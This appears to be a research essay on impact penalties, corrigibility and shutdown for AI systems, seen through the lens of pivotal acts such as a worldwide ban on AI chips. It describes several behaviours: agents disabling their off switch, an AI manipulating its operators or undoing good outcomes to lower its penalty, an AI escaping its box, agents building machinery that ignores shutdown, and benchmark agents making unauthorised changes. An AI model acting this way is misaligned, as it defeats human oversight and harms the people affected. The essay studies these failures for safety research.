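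An AI penalized for changes from the starting state might well stop rival AI projects without being told to, since a superintelligence would change the world irreversibly. But it would have the same reason to stop people from building houses, having children or eating lunch. If the baseline is instead what would happen if the AI did nothing, the AI has no reason to interfere, because the changes other people make would have happened anyway. A catastrophe caused by somebody else's AI would also have happened anyway, so preventing it departs from the baseline and may be penalized.

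Whether an impact measure penalizes a lasting change depends on how it treats gains in what the agent can bring about. A second simulation by Krakovna and colleagues resembles a small pivotal act. A vase on a belt will fall and break unless the agent takes it off. If the measure counts only losses and ignores distance (*δ* = 1), the rescue carries no penalty, since the agent could still put the vase back and let it break. By the same reasoning, an AI would incur no penalty for preventing a catastrophe that it could still cause. If the measure also counts gains, the agent is penalized for rescuing the vase.

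Penalizing only losses undermines shutdown, even though it seems to suit a pivotal act. Turner and colleagues also penalize gains, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone misses this. In their tests and in those of Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch. Among these designs, ignoring gains leaves both a rescue and resistance to shutdown unpenalized. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains makes it harder for an agent to bring about desirable change.

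An AI may also reduce its penalty by controlling everything that could depart from the baseline. If it must act repeatedly and each action disturbs the weather, it could build a weather-control system during its first task so that later tasks cause less disturbance. It could manipulate its operators into behaving as they would have if it had stayed idle. It could even spread far beyond Earth to hold everything else in the expected state. Such plans have a huge impact in the ordinary sense, and a good measure would penalise them heavily. But a formula that adds up departures from a forecast might give them a lower total penalty if the initial penalty were smaller than the later reductions. This matters more for an AI that keeps a halt in force for decades than for one that acts once, because it has more later departures to prevent.

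### When everything counts as impact

A penalty influences an agent only if it is higher for some plans than for others. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that every action physically alters the whole future within its reach, because the particles it moves go on to move others. A measure that counted any difference at all would therefore give every plan the maximum score, and the agent would behave as if it had no penalty.

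Krakovna and colleagues found a milder case in a measure they call unreachability, which penalizes an agent according to how hard it is to get back to the baseline. The penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. In one of their simulations, an agent must move a box to get past. It can push the box sideways, where it can still move it later, or take a shorter route that jams the box in a corner permanently. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so both get a penalty of 1 and the agent takes the shorter route. For the same reason, an AI with this penalty would reach the maximum as soon as it carried out an irreversible pivotal act, and any further damage would not increase the penalty.

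Relative reachability avoids the problem in the box simulation because pushing the box into the corner rules out more states than pushing it sideways. But an average loss of reachability cannot exceed 1, so if the intended effect is big enough, the penalty could rise only a little further for side effects. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal brings the penalty to its maximum, because the simulation ends and the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing is therefore *λ* · 1, and the reward is 1. If the weight *λ* is above 1, the agent never finishes.

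Chaotic systems cause problems even without a ceiling. If a robot's ordinary movements change next month's weather, every plan that involves movement has a large impact. Lindner and colleagues expect the robot to do nothing for most penalty weights. If its designers lower the weight until the robot moves, the penalty no longer separates a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. Greater ability makes this worse, because an AI that predicts consequences in more detail finds more effects that add to the penalty. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) repeat the argument that an AI's actions might push the Earth very slightly to one side, which could shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, that shift would count for far more than killing everyone.

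Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by billions of varied but coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty then compares the probabilities of these facts if the AI is on with their probabilities if it is off. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, the voter changes sides and a tied election goes the other way. Nobody could have predicted this, so the probabilities hardly change and the penalty is almost zero. This treats accidents sensibly, but it doesn't reduce the penalty for a pivotal act, whose main effect is predictable because the AI and its operators have planned it.

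### Choosing the weight

Suppose an AI has two plans for a task. A good plan earns a reward of 10 and has an impact of 8. A ruinous variant is slightly more effective, with a reward of 11, and has an impact of 9. Doing nothing scores 0. The AI prefers the good plan to the ruinous one if

10 − 8*λ* > 11 − 9*λ*, which means *λ* > 1,

and it prefers the good plan to doing nothing if

10 − 8*λ* > 0, which means *λ* < 1.25.

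The AI chooses the good plan only if the weight is between 1 and 1.25. Below 1 it carries out the ruinous variant, and above 1.25 it does nothing. If the ruinous variant also has an impact of 8, the AI chooses it whenever the weight is low enough for the AI to act. More generally, a suitable weight exists only if the ruinous variant earns less reward per unit of impact than the good plan. Here the ruinous variant earns 11/9, or about 1.22, and the good plan earns 10/8, or 1.25, which is why the range is so narrow. The penalty depends on the size of a plan's effects, regardless of whether they are good.

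Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another produces more waste, all of it harmless. The AI chooses the toxic reaction at any penalty weight that lets the plant run.

A pivotal act narrows the range further, because the intended effect adds to the impact of every plan that succeeds. If it adds an amount *C* to the impact of both plans in the example, the lower limit on the weight is still 1, but the upper limit falls to 10/(8 + *C*). Once *C* reaches 2, no weight selects the good plan. For an act that changes the future of civilisation, *C* would presumably be far larger than any difference between the side effects of two plans.

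The designers could compensate by offering a much larger reward for success. If *C* = 1,000, they could add 2,000 to the reward for both plans and set the weight at 1.5. The good plan would then score 2,010 − 1.5 × 1,008 = 498 and the ruinous one 497.5, so the AI would choose correctly. But the larger reward can also outweigh the penalty for severe side effects. If the good plan becomes impossible, the AI will accept an alternative with a reward of 2,010 and a total impact of 1,300, because 2,010 − 1.5 × 1,300 = 60, which is still more than 0. That allows side effects of 300, when an impact of 9 was ruinous in the original example.

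Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying a reckless agent. Lindner and colleagues reply that the weight may jump over the safe range. In the original example, a designer who starts at 2.4 and goes down in steps of 0.5 moves from 1.4, where the AI does nothing, to 0.9, where it carries out the ruinous plan. Smaller steps help if a safe range exists, but the designer must also recognise the good plan when it appears, and a pivotal act can't be tested at full scale first. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati adjust the weight automatically during use, raising it after each bad outcome. They acknowledge that this works less well for very rare catastrophes.

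### Experiments on side effects

The early experiments used gridworlds, simulations in which an agent moves between squares on a small board. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in the sushi, vase and box gridworlds with every combination of baseline and measure, and averaged the results over twenty runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. The penalty created the problem in the sushi and vase gridworlds. In the sushi gridworld, agents with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents trained with the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0. In the vase gridworld, agents with no penalty scored 0.98, while agents trained with relative reachability, the inaction baseline and a discount for distance scored 0 because they rescued the vase and then put it back. The penalty helped in the box gridworld, where agents with no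 penalty scored 0 and agents trained with either measure scored close to 1 with any baseline.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds to test whether an agent would jam a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt or block a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary agent failed the first three tests. Their full method, which used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses, passed all five, and relative reachability in its original form passed three. They also changed one design choice at a time. The method failed on the off switch and the pallet with the starting-state baseline, on the vase with the inaction baseline, and on the off switch when it penalised only losses. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. This is the most encouraging result of the period, because it suggests that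 designers don't need to know which goals matter. However, the full method relied on a perfect model of a tiny world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test.

The 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues gives an agent an incentive to preserve the ability to do future tasks. It eliminated side effects in small gridworlds when the agent computed it exactly. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact computation ran out of memory, and an approximate version averaged 1.04 side effects per attempt, against 3 for an agent without the incentive. For each gridworld, they chose the strongest incentive that still let the agent do its task. In the 2018 experiments, they chose the weight that scored best on a measure of what the designers really wanted, which the agent could not see. The results therefore show what a penalty can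 do once someone has found a good weight by repeated trials.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Small disturbances can spread a long way. The agent earns points by creating some patterns and removing others, while fragile green patterns nearby have no effect on its reward. The test samples 1,000 successive states from a run with the agent and 1,000 from a run without it, and measures how far the green cells have moved on average. It uses many states rather than single ones because parts of the grid can be random or chaotic. The trained agents did their tasks well but caused large side effects, and a simple penalty made them safe only in limited situations. The score leaves out the main difficulty of a pivotal act, because a cell's colour shows in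 advance whether a change to it is intended.

Language-model agents, which carry out written requests with software tools, now allow more realistic tests. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of permitted changes, and a program checked the model's changes against this list. For example, a model might correctly cancel one meeting but then cancel the whole series. Models made an unauthorised change in 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks.

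Much of the trouble came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. The models were told to ask in such cases, but acted without asking in 38.8 percent of them. When the request was clear and the model achieved the goal, 4.1 percent of runs still included an unauthorised change. About half of all runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the organisation, for instance through an email that nobody could take back. Telling three of the models to seek confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent, but also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

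Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates may not describe the current ones. The benchmark also counts any unpermitted change as a violation regardless of its size, whether it is a stray comment on an internal ticket or a confidential email to a customer. That works for office tasks, where someone can list the permitted changes in advance and the intended effect is a forwarded message or a rescheduled meeting.

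## Exempting the intended effect from the penalty

Naiff and Goel describe low impact as the "do nothing else" part of an order, so the obvious fix is to penalise side effects and exempt the intended effect. For a pivotal act, this would remove the amount *C* that the act adds to the impact of every successful plan. The penalty's weight would then only have to separate plans by their side effects, as it does for smaller tasks.

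Exempting an intended effect is difficult because the effect has consequences that the order does not mention. A patient cured of cancer lives for another thirty years, spends money, votes and perhaps has children. The designers want the AI not to interfere with these consequences, so the exemption has to cover them too.

### Penalties for success

Without an exemption, a pivotal act can by itself incur the maximum penalty if the penalty is capped. *Low impact* points out that even if there is no cap, the AI has a reason to prefer a version of the act that does less good. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50 percent, the penalty is proportional to any change in this chance, and operators order the AI to melt the world's AI chips. If it melts them now, the chance falls to 10 percent. If it waits until the manufacturers have filled their warehouses with spare parts, the chance falls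 only to 45 percent. Both plans fulfil the order, but the penalty for acting now is eight times as large.

The AI could also carry out the effective plan and then cancel the benefit, for example by building random generators of hostile AIs to return the danger to its old level. Yudkowsky's *AI Alignment* gives a medical example of this offsetting: "If cancer cured, make sure the patient still dies."

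In a comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an early post about such penalties, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that only answers questions. One of its answers makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Another commenter replied that an AI whose reward is at most 1, and which can always do nothing, will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. It therefore won't destroy Florida if destruction on that scale reliably has a penalty above 1. Such a cap doesn't help with a pivotal act. If the act alone has a penalty of 3, and the act followed by an offset has a penalty of 0.5, the cap rules out the act alone but still permits the version with the offset, which is useless.

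Designers shouldn't forbid all offsetting, because some of it is good. Lindner and colleagues propose that an AI should be free to undo what it did as a means to the task, such as opening a door, but should not undo the consequences of completing the task. An AI that melts chips should therefore call back its machines afterwards and leave the chips melted.

### Rewarding a result that lasts

One way to prevent bad offsetting is to change the reward and leave the penalty as it is. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) uses the example of the vase on the conveyor belt, but gives the AI a reward of 1 at every step at which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it off. If the AI puts the vase back and lets it break, it loses all the later rewards, so it leaves the vase off the belt as long as the reward per step exceeds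 the penalty per step. Vika argues that designers can't be expected to list everything an AI should not do, but that saying what the task should achieve is a normal part of setting a reward.

Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward high enough to stop the AI from reversing its work may also make it pursue the rewarded states despite their harmful side effects. Some tasks have no moment of completion. And an AI that keeps earning rewards after the task is done has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. The last is especially bad for an act that needs upkeep, because an AI rewarded for every year without dangerous AI would lose reward if it were switched off, even if the operators had a good reason.

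Vika also suggests rewarding the AI once and restarting the baseline then. After the AI has melted the chips and received its reward, the penalty compares the world with one in which the chips are already gone, so the AI gains nothing by replacing them. This suits a change that needs no upkeep. But the new baseline also includes any harm the AI has done by then, so the AI no longer has a reason to repair it. Vika would add forecasts at each restart so that the penalty still covers delayed effects.

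### Exempting whatever follows from the task

Taylor (2016) discusses an AI that builds a house for its operator. Living in the house would affect the operator's career and the local economy, so the AI might get a lower impact score by finishing the house and keeping the operator out. Taylor suggests separating out "follow-on effects", the effects that achieving the goal causes. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar idea using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The designers find the goal in the graph, and the AI may not interfere with the effects that follow from it, though it may still undo changes elsewhere.

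Which effects are exempt depends on how finely the diagram divides the world. Suppose the AI uses the self-copying pink paint. If the diagram has a single entry for "the AI has painted the cars", both the copying and the owners' surprise follow from that entry and escape the penalty. *Low impact* objects to the exemption for this reason. A finer diagram would have one entry for the colour of the cars and another for the material of the paint. The owners' surprise results from the colour, but the copying results from the material, so only the surprise would be exempt.

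The finer diagram deals with the pink cars, but a goal can have bad consequences however the AI achieves it. Taylor acknowledges that follow-on effects and intended effects do not match perfectly. A badly designed house may collapse years later, which nobody intended, and spending money on materials is acceptable although it does not follow from the finished house. A pivotal act has the same problem on a larger scale. If the goal is to melt the world's AI chips, the exemption covers the loss of computers at hospitals that use the same chips as well as at AI developers, because both losses follow from the goal.

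The penalty could apply to devices that keep destroying chips, depending on what the AI is told to do. If it is told to melt today's chips, the devices' patrols next year are not a consequence of those chips being gone, so the penalty applies to them. If it is told to keep the world free of AI chips for thirty years, the patrols are part of the task. The exemption then has no clear starting point, because the goal is not complete until the thirty years are over. Lindner and colleagues offer their method only for tasks with a distinct goal state and leave its extension to other tasks open.

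### Exempting what most methods have in common

*Low impact* also considers a narrower exemption that would cover only consequences that occur under most ways of doing the task. Almost any way of painting cars pink leads people to notice, but few ways fill the world with self-copying machines. The rule would therefore exempt the first consequence but not the second, without judging whether self-copying machines are bad.

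To apply it, the designers need a way to count methods. If there are a thousand ordinary pink paints, and the AI can design a million kinds of self-copying paint, most individual plans involve self-copying paint. Counting broad types of method instead would avoid this, but the designers would have to decide what makes two plans the same type.

Typical consequences can also be bad. Operators who tell an AI to shut down a nuclear power station want it to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if most ways of shutting the station down would release some. Most ways of destroying every AI chip on Earth would probably kill people, so the rule would exempt deaths that a careful plan could avoid. If most ways of maintaining a chip ban involved armed patrols, the rule would exempt those too.

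### Lists and warnings

Operators could instead list the consequences they accept. For a cancer cure, they might accept that people feel healthier and that a larger population uses more resources, and tell the AI to minimise all other effects. *Low impact* suggests that this could work if an AI's normal tasks have only a limited number of good consequences.

A list for a pivotal act is much harder to write. The entry "humanity survives" covers all of later history, including futures the operators would hate. Entries narrow enough to exclude those futures would have to describe centuries that nobody can predict. The AI would also have an incentive to influence the list, since every consequence it persuades the operators to add lowers its penalty. Enforcement devices are easy to list, for example as "machines that destroy AI chips until 2060", but that entry does not specify what the machines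 may do when they find an AI chip inside a hospital scanner.

The most modest proposal uses the impact measure only to sort a plan's effects by size, so that operators can review the largest ones before they approve the plan. They could accept the improvement in humanity's prospects and reject the self-copying paint. The measure would have to reliably bring every effect that people would consider large to the operators' attention, but it would not need to tell good effects from bad ones. This suits an act that is complete within days, but it works less well for devices that adapt for decades, because most of the decisions those devices will make are not yet in the plan when operators approve it.

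### Learning which changes people would call important

Christiano argued in the comments on *Low impact* that an AI could learn the distinction from people. It would predict whether a person would call a change problematic if asked, and avoid the change if the answer was likely to be yes. If it correctly predicted that people would welcome the consequences of a cancer cure, it would have no reason to cancel them.

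Christiano did not think this required the AI to understand human values fully. If the AI can recognise big changes but can't tell which are important, and 1 percent of them are, a reasonable learner should predict at least as well as a program that gives every big change a 1 percent chance of being important. An AI that predicts badly will be unsure about many changes, and can respond with caution. He added that learning has a better record than handwritten definitions, that it fits existing systems more easily, and that low impact seemed unlikely to have a clean definition.

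Yudkowsky replied that people can check only so many warnings. He imagined ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440. If the AI notices a catastrophic effect but ranks it 1,000th, the checkers will not reach it that day. He expected any procedure strict enough to catch every disaster to produce a huge number of false alarms, because a limited AI would lack the knowledge to distinguish disasters from harmless effects.

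These numbers are only an illustration, and a team could deal with a list of 1,000 warnings by waiting. At 440 checks a day, the checkers would reach the last warning on the third day, and they could check all 1,000 in detail in 25 days. A group preparing a pivotal act could probably wait that long. A million warnings, however, would take more than six years even with quick checks included.

The order of the list matters as much as its length. In Christiano's minimal case, every big change has the same 1 percent chance of being important, so the AI has no basis for ranking them. Among 1,000 big changes, about 10 would be important, and a day's checks would find only 4 or 5 of them on average. The AI has to do considerably better than this before the checkers can rely on its ranking.

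Yudkowsky also worried that nobody would understand what the AI had learned. The learned measure might judge familiar plans correctly but misjudge a strange one, particularly if the AI's planning process was searching for plans that would pass. Christiano was also concerned about the change from a weak AI with simple plans to a smarter AI with clever ones, and asked whether Yudkowsky expected a measure specified by hand to work better after that change. Yudkowsky answered that if low impact has an understandable core, designers who know that core can be more confident about new cases. That would be an advantage, but nobody has found such a core. Pivotal acts are also hard for a learned measure, because people have never judged a real one and the AI would have to extrapolate from their judgments of much smaller decisions.

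### Large effects from low-impact AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein try to permit one chosen effect while strictly penalizing all others. In their simplest design, the AI sits in a sealed box and sends out a message. If the AI is off, a random generator sends a message instead. The penalty is based on how the world with the AI on differs from the world with it off, given the same message, so it covers any influence the AI has by other routes. The penalty does not restrict the message itself, which could still be very dangerous.

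A better version exempts a result instead of a message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and the operators later announce whether it outperformed all the others. A random recommendation would succeed one time in a thousand. The penalty compares the world in which the AI's advice succeeded with the world in which random advice happened to succeed. The AI can therefore make success much more likely, but the world should otherwise look like one in which the operators were lucky. This exempts the success and its ordinary consequences without anyone having to list them.

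The comparison is reassuring only if success without the AI is not too improbable. Otherwise, a world in which it happened would be very strange, and resembling that world would be no evidence of safety. A chance of one in a thousand may be acceptable, but a plan that requires thirty correct choices, each among ten options, has only a one in 10^30 chance of succeeding at random. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that a human could write the alternative message, which would improve the odds. Their method might then suit a solution to alignment that human researchers could plausibly have found, but it would not suit microscopic machines that no human team could design.

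Their most ambitious construction uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it given the right coordinates. Saving the Earth is a very large impact, so a single low-impact AI would not help. The operators therefore ask Alice only for the *x*-coordinate and Bob only for the *y*-coordinate. Alice in effect maximises the expected value of *u* − *μR* given that Bob is off. If Bob is off, the laser misses without a correct *y*-coordinate, so Alice can give the correct *x*-coordinate with almost no impact. Bob reasons in the same way about Alice. Both are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

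Armstrong described the idea earlier in *high impact from low impact*. It does not require Alice to hold a false belief, although one commenter there called it an attempt to outsmart the AI. Alice's objective gives no weight to what happens if Bob is on, so the construction allows Alice to be almost certain that Bob is on.

Another commenter found a more serious problem. Alice cares only about worlds where the asteroid hits, so it can ignore any harm that the impact would prevent. It could raise money for more computers through a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and recruit only people who would not withdraw their savings before the asteroid arrived. If the laser works, those people survive and lose their money. An AI that contributes to a pivotal act on the assumption that the act will fail has the same problem. If it expects a hostile AI to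 kill everyone in two years, it has no reason to avoid causing harm that would occur after that.

The construction also assumes that Alice builds nothing that behaves differently when Bob is on. *high impact from low impact continued* calls this assumption a critical flaw, because Alice could make a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. The post suggests requiring that even a superintelligent observer of Alice's output could not deduce that Bob's status matters, but says this idea needs more work.

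Much of the safety in the example comes from the laser. The pair of coordinates is supposed only to aim it, so the operators know roughly what the combined output will do. A commenter on *link paper on reduced impact ideas* doubted even this, because if the AI has to work out the physics for itself, the "correct" coordinate might influence the world in some unintended way. The problem would be much worse if Alice and Bob each designed half of a machine that destroys chips. Each would consider only the worlds in which the other half was missing, so neither would be penalised for damage that only the complete machine could do.

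Effects that need upkeep are harder to exempt. Deflecting an asteroid takes one set of coordinates, but a chip ban needs new instructions whenever somebody finds a way around it. To supply them, Alice and Bob would have to keep observing the world, and they would see evidence that both were on. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the design fails for robots that can observe each other, because each must act as if the other were off and invent complicated explanations for what it sees. Operators might start a new pair of AIs for each instruction and switch them off afterwards, but then people would be doing the upkeep. A series of low-impact AIs can also have a large combined impact that nobody intended. Armstrong and Levinstein would make each AI indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch for one problem that doesn't guarantee against others.

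### Whether the exemption needs a judgement of value

In the comments on Vika's post, Armstrong argued that an impact measure needs information about which effects matter, because a dead pedestrian is a disaster and a pigeon that flies off the road is not. Vika replied that a measure of lost options could distinguish these cases, since killing the pedestrian removes more options. Another commenter asked how such a measure would weigh one person against some number of pigeons or cats. Turner answered that a measure without this information might still stop an AI from seizing power, but that avoiding all undesirable side effects would require it, partly because some of them depend on what people value. Vika agreed that impact measures probably need at least some of this information, and suggested that an AI could learn some of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

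The designers of a pivotal act have to judge which of its effects are intended and which are harmful side effects. Melting chips may both delay dangerous AI and harm hospitals, and the cause, size and frequency of these effects do not show which one is the purpose. But this judgement can be much narrower than a complete account of human values. Operators who order a single change can examine its main consequences and decide beforehand whether to accept them. If they leave enforcement devices running, somebody has to keep making such decisions for as long as the devices operate.

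## What a shutdown or abort command covers

The people who supervise enforcement devices need a way to stop them when something goes wrong. If an AI runs on a single computer, its operators can save its state and cut the power. Once the AI has released machines, a stop command must reach those machines too, and stopping them halfway may do harm.

### The button and the heavy machinery

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduce the problem to three steps. The agent takes a first action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent, having observed which, takes a second action. The programmers have written two scoring rules. The normal rule *N* describes the task and may contain mistakes, while the shutdown rule *S* rewards the agent for shutting down safely. They want to combine the two into a single rule that meets five conditions:

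1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it does as well as it can under *N*.

The simplest combination applies *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* if somebody does. This fails unless both have the same expected score. An agent that expects 100 points from the task and 10 from shutting down will sacrifice part of the task to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 1,000 points, the agent will have an incentive to get the button pressed, and may deliberately do something harmful to alarm the programmers into pressing it.

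Utility indifference, a method based on an idea of Armstrong's, removes the difference. After a press, the agent receives its score under *S* plus an adjustment that depends on its first action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*].

E is the expected score. The first term adds the score the agent would have expected from the task, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The agent now expects the same total with or without a press, so it will not give up any score to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down after a press, because by then the adjustment is a fixed amount and only *S* varies across its remaining options.

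The method fails the fourth condition. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the software for heavy machinery at the start of a construction project. The agent can make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the button, but this takes a little extra work. Suppose the extra work loses one point, and machinery that doesn't respond to the button scores −1,000 under *S*.

| | Machinery obeys | Machinery ignores the button |
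|---|---|---|
| Expected task score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Expected shutdown score after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment *f* | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

Without the adjustment, and with a 10 percent chance of a button press, obedient machinery would be worth 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 points and disobedient machinery 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. With the adjustment, the agent expects 99 points from obedient machinery and 100 from disobedient machinery, however likely a press is, so it builds machinery that ignores the button. Raising the harm to a million points does not change this choice, because the adjustment rises by the same amount. Theorem 6 in the paper states generally that the agent takes the action with the higher expected task score, however small the gain and however much worse the shutdown would go. An indifferent AI designing machines to melt chips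 would leave out the stop-signal receiver if the receiver slowed the machines even slightly.

The programmers could penalize the agent for building machines that have no off switch. Soares and colleagues expect such penalties to fail, because the agent would still have a reason to search for designs that the penalty does not cover. The programmers also cannot demand obedience above all else, since an agent might then use vast resources to check repeatedly that it could be shut down.

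Indifference also leads to strange gambles, because the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the shutdown button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It expects 5 points if it only watches. It expects 10 if it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. In the same way, an AI could choose a pivotal act with a 5 percent chance of success, arrange for its own shutdown whenever the act fails, and score the plan as if success were certain.

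*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes causal indifference, a later method of Taylor's that repairs the fourth condition. The method adds the task score the agent would expect if the instruction were fixed at "continue" to the shutdown score it would expect if the instruction were fixed at "stop". In the example, obedient machinery gets 99 + 0 = 99 and disobedient machinery gets 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent does the extra work. However, the method gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed, and people who don't know what the machinery is doing may not know when to stop it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* questions a closely related proposal because an agent that treats the button as unconnected to everything else may misjudge the real world, where people press it for reasons.

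### What it means to shut down

All these methods assume that the programmers can write the rule *S*, which requires deciding what counts as shutting down. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the command arrives after it has started constructing a building. It could stop controlling its heavy machinery immediately, which might endanger people nearby. It could dismantle everything it has started, but then parts of the agent would have to stay active for hours or days. A middle course would be to make the site safe by lowering loads and securing walls, and leave the rest as it is.

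The more thoroughly the agent cleans up, the longer it has to keep working after the operators have told it to stop. If they gave the command because they no longer trust the agent, this defeats much of the command's purpose. An immediate halt avoids this but may leave hazards behind. If the agent had released microscopic machines, a halt would leave them dormant wherever they had spread, and somebody might collect them and learn to restart them. An instruction to dispose of dangerous materials first would need careful wording, because an agent might satisfy it in a way that nobody wanted.

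Arbital describes the desired behaviour as halting current tasks in a way that minimises their further impact, then doing almost nothing. Carey and Everitt want the agent to end its influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user. Both descriptions fit the building site, but they fit an enforcement system less well, because ending enforcement may have larger consequences than anything else the system does.

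### Aborting a pivotal act at three stages

Yudkowsky's standard for an abortable plan is stricter than shutdown, because the unfinished job and the abort together must leave the world almost as it was. In the car example, every painting machine the AI builds, and every copy of those machines, would have to destroy itself on command. How far a pivotal act can meet this standard depends on when the command comes.

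Before release, the AI has designs and perhaps some samples in a laboratory. An abort deletes the designs and destroys the samples. The operators still remember what they learned, but little else has changed.

During the act, the order of the steps determines how long the plan stays abortable. If the machines melt chips as soon as they find them, the plan stops being abortable at the first data centre, because no command can restore a melted chip. An abort halfway through might be worse than finishing or never starting. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as in the earlier estimate, losing half the world's AI computing power delays developers by only ln(2)/ln(6) ≈ 0.39 years, or less than five months. The developers whose chips survived would also gain a lead over the others, and governments would be looking for whoever had attacked the data centres.

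The AI could avoid most of this by having the machines spread first, wait, and melt the chips only after a final confirmation. If spreading took a month and melting took an hour, the operators could abort cleanly until the last hour. The machines would have to stay undiscovered while they waited, but the operators could use that time to check where the machines had gone and whether they had harmed anything.

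If an abort command had to return the world to its earlier state, aborting after the chips have melted would require the AI to replace them. The operators must therefore let the command expire when the task is complete. The command still serves its purpose, which is to let people stop a mistake in progress. Operators can have full power to abort the task before completion even if its effect is permanent, so the shutdown requirement does not rule out every pivotal act.

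Devices that keep destroying new chips never finish their task. If the stop command covers them, using it ends the protection and developers can start rebuilding. If it covers only the AI that made them, the protection continues, but nobody can stop the devices. Designers could make only some devices obey the command, or have them all expire on a set date. An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but designers must still decide whether each device will obey the command until then.

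Of these two choices, stoppable devices fit the safety proposals better. They can still provide lasting protection, but only as long as nobody uses the command wrongly.

### Who holds the unlock

Someone must control the unlock that ends a temporary halt. If the halt is enforced by devices that obey a stop command, the emergency stop and the unlock are physically the same event, because both make the devices stop working. But many people should be able to stop the devices within minutes if they begin destroying hospital equipment, while ending a worldwide halt should be slow and difficult.

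Suppose ten people hold the command, and each has a 1 percent chance every year of giving in to threats, taking a bribe or wrongly concluding that it is safe to end the halt. If any one of them can use the command alone, and their failures are independent, the chance that the halt survives thirty years is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. With a single holder it is 0.99^30, or about 74 percent. If seven of the ten must act together, independent failures almost never end the halt. But one government could arrest all ten, or all ten could believe the same faulty safety argument. Requiring seven holders also slows an emergency stop and lets any four block a justified unlock.

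One compromise would let any holder pause the devices for a day but require a large majority for the permanent release. The devices would restart automatically after a pause, even if the holder who ordered it objected, so that holder would not have a complete stop command. A captured holder could also order a new pause every day. Limiting the number of pauses would prevent this, but would also limit the response to a real fault that kept coming back.

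A mistaken operator might lift the halt because a new alignment method looked sound, and other developers could then build dangerous systems before anyone found the flaw. A captured operator might do something worse and lift the halt only for its captor. Enforcers that adapt need some way to receive new rules, and a government that controlled this channel could exempt its own data centres while the devices kept destroying everyone else's. It would then have the world's only advanced AI project and machines to protect its monopoly.

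Carey and Everitt acknowledge that some users will make unreasonable or harmful requests and that designers must then restrict those users' control. They would prefer a system that answers to some democratic process, although such a process can also produce bad requests. For an enforcement system, a restriction might mean refusing to stop until safe AI exists. The system would then have to judge for itself when that had happened, and its operators could no longer shut it down.

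### When stopping does no harm

Carey and Everitt give three conditions that must hold for people to be safe with an AI they can switch off. Obedience means that a request for shutdown always shuts down the system and any subagents. Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever stopping looks better for them than continuing, given what they know. Caution means that stopping has an expected value of at least 0 for the human, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

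If the human is vigilant and the system is obedient and cautious, the human can expect an outcome of at least 0, the neutral level. A vigilant human asks for shutdown when continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, continuing looks at least as good as stopping. Caution ensures that stopping is acceptable on average. Without caution, a system could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if continuing is worth −4 and stopping is worth −5, a vigilant human lets the system run and ends up below the neutral level, even though the system would have obeyed a shutdown command.

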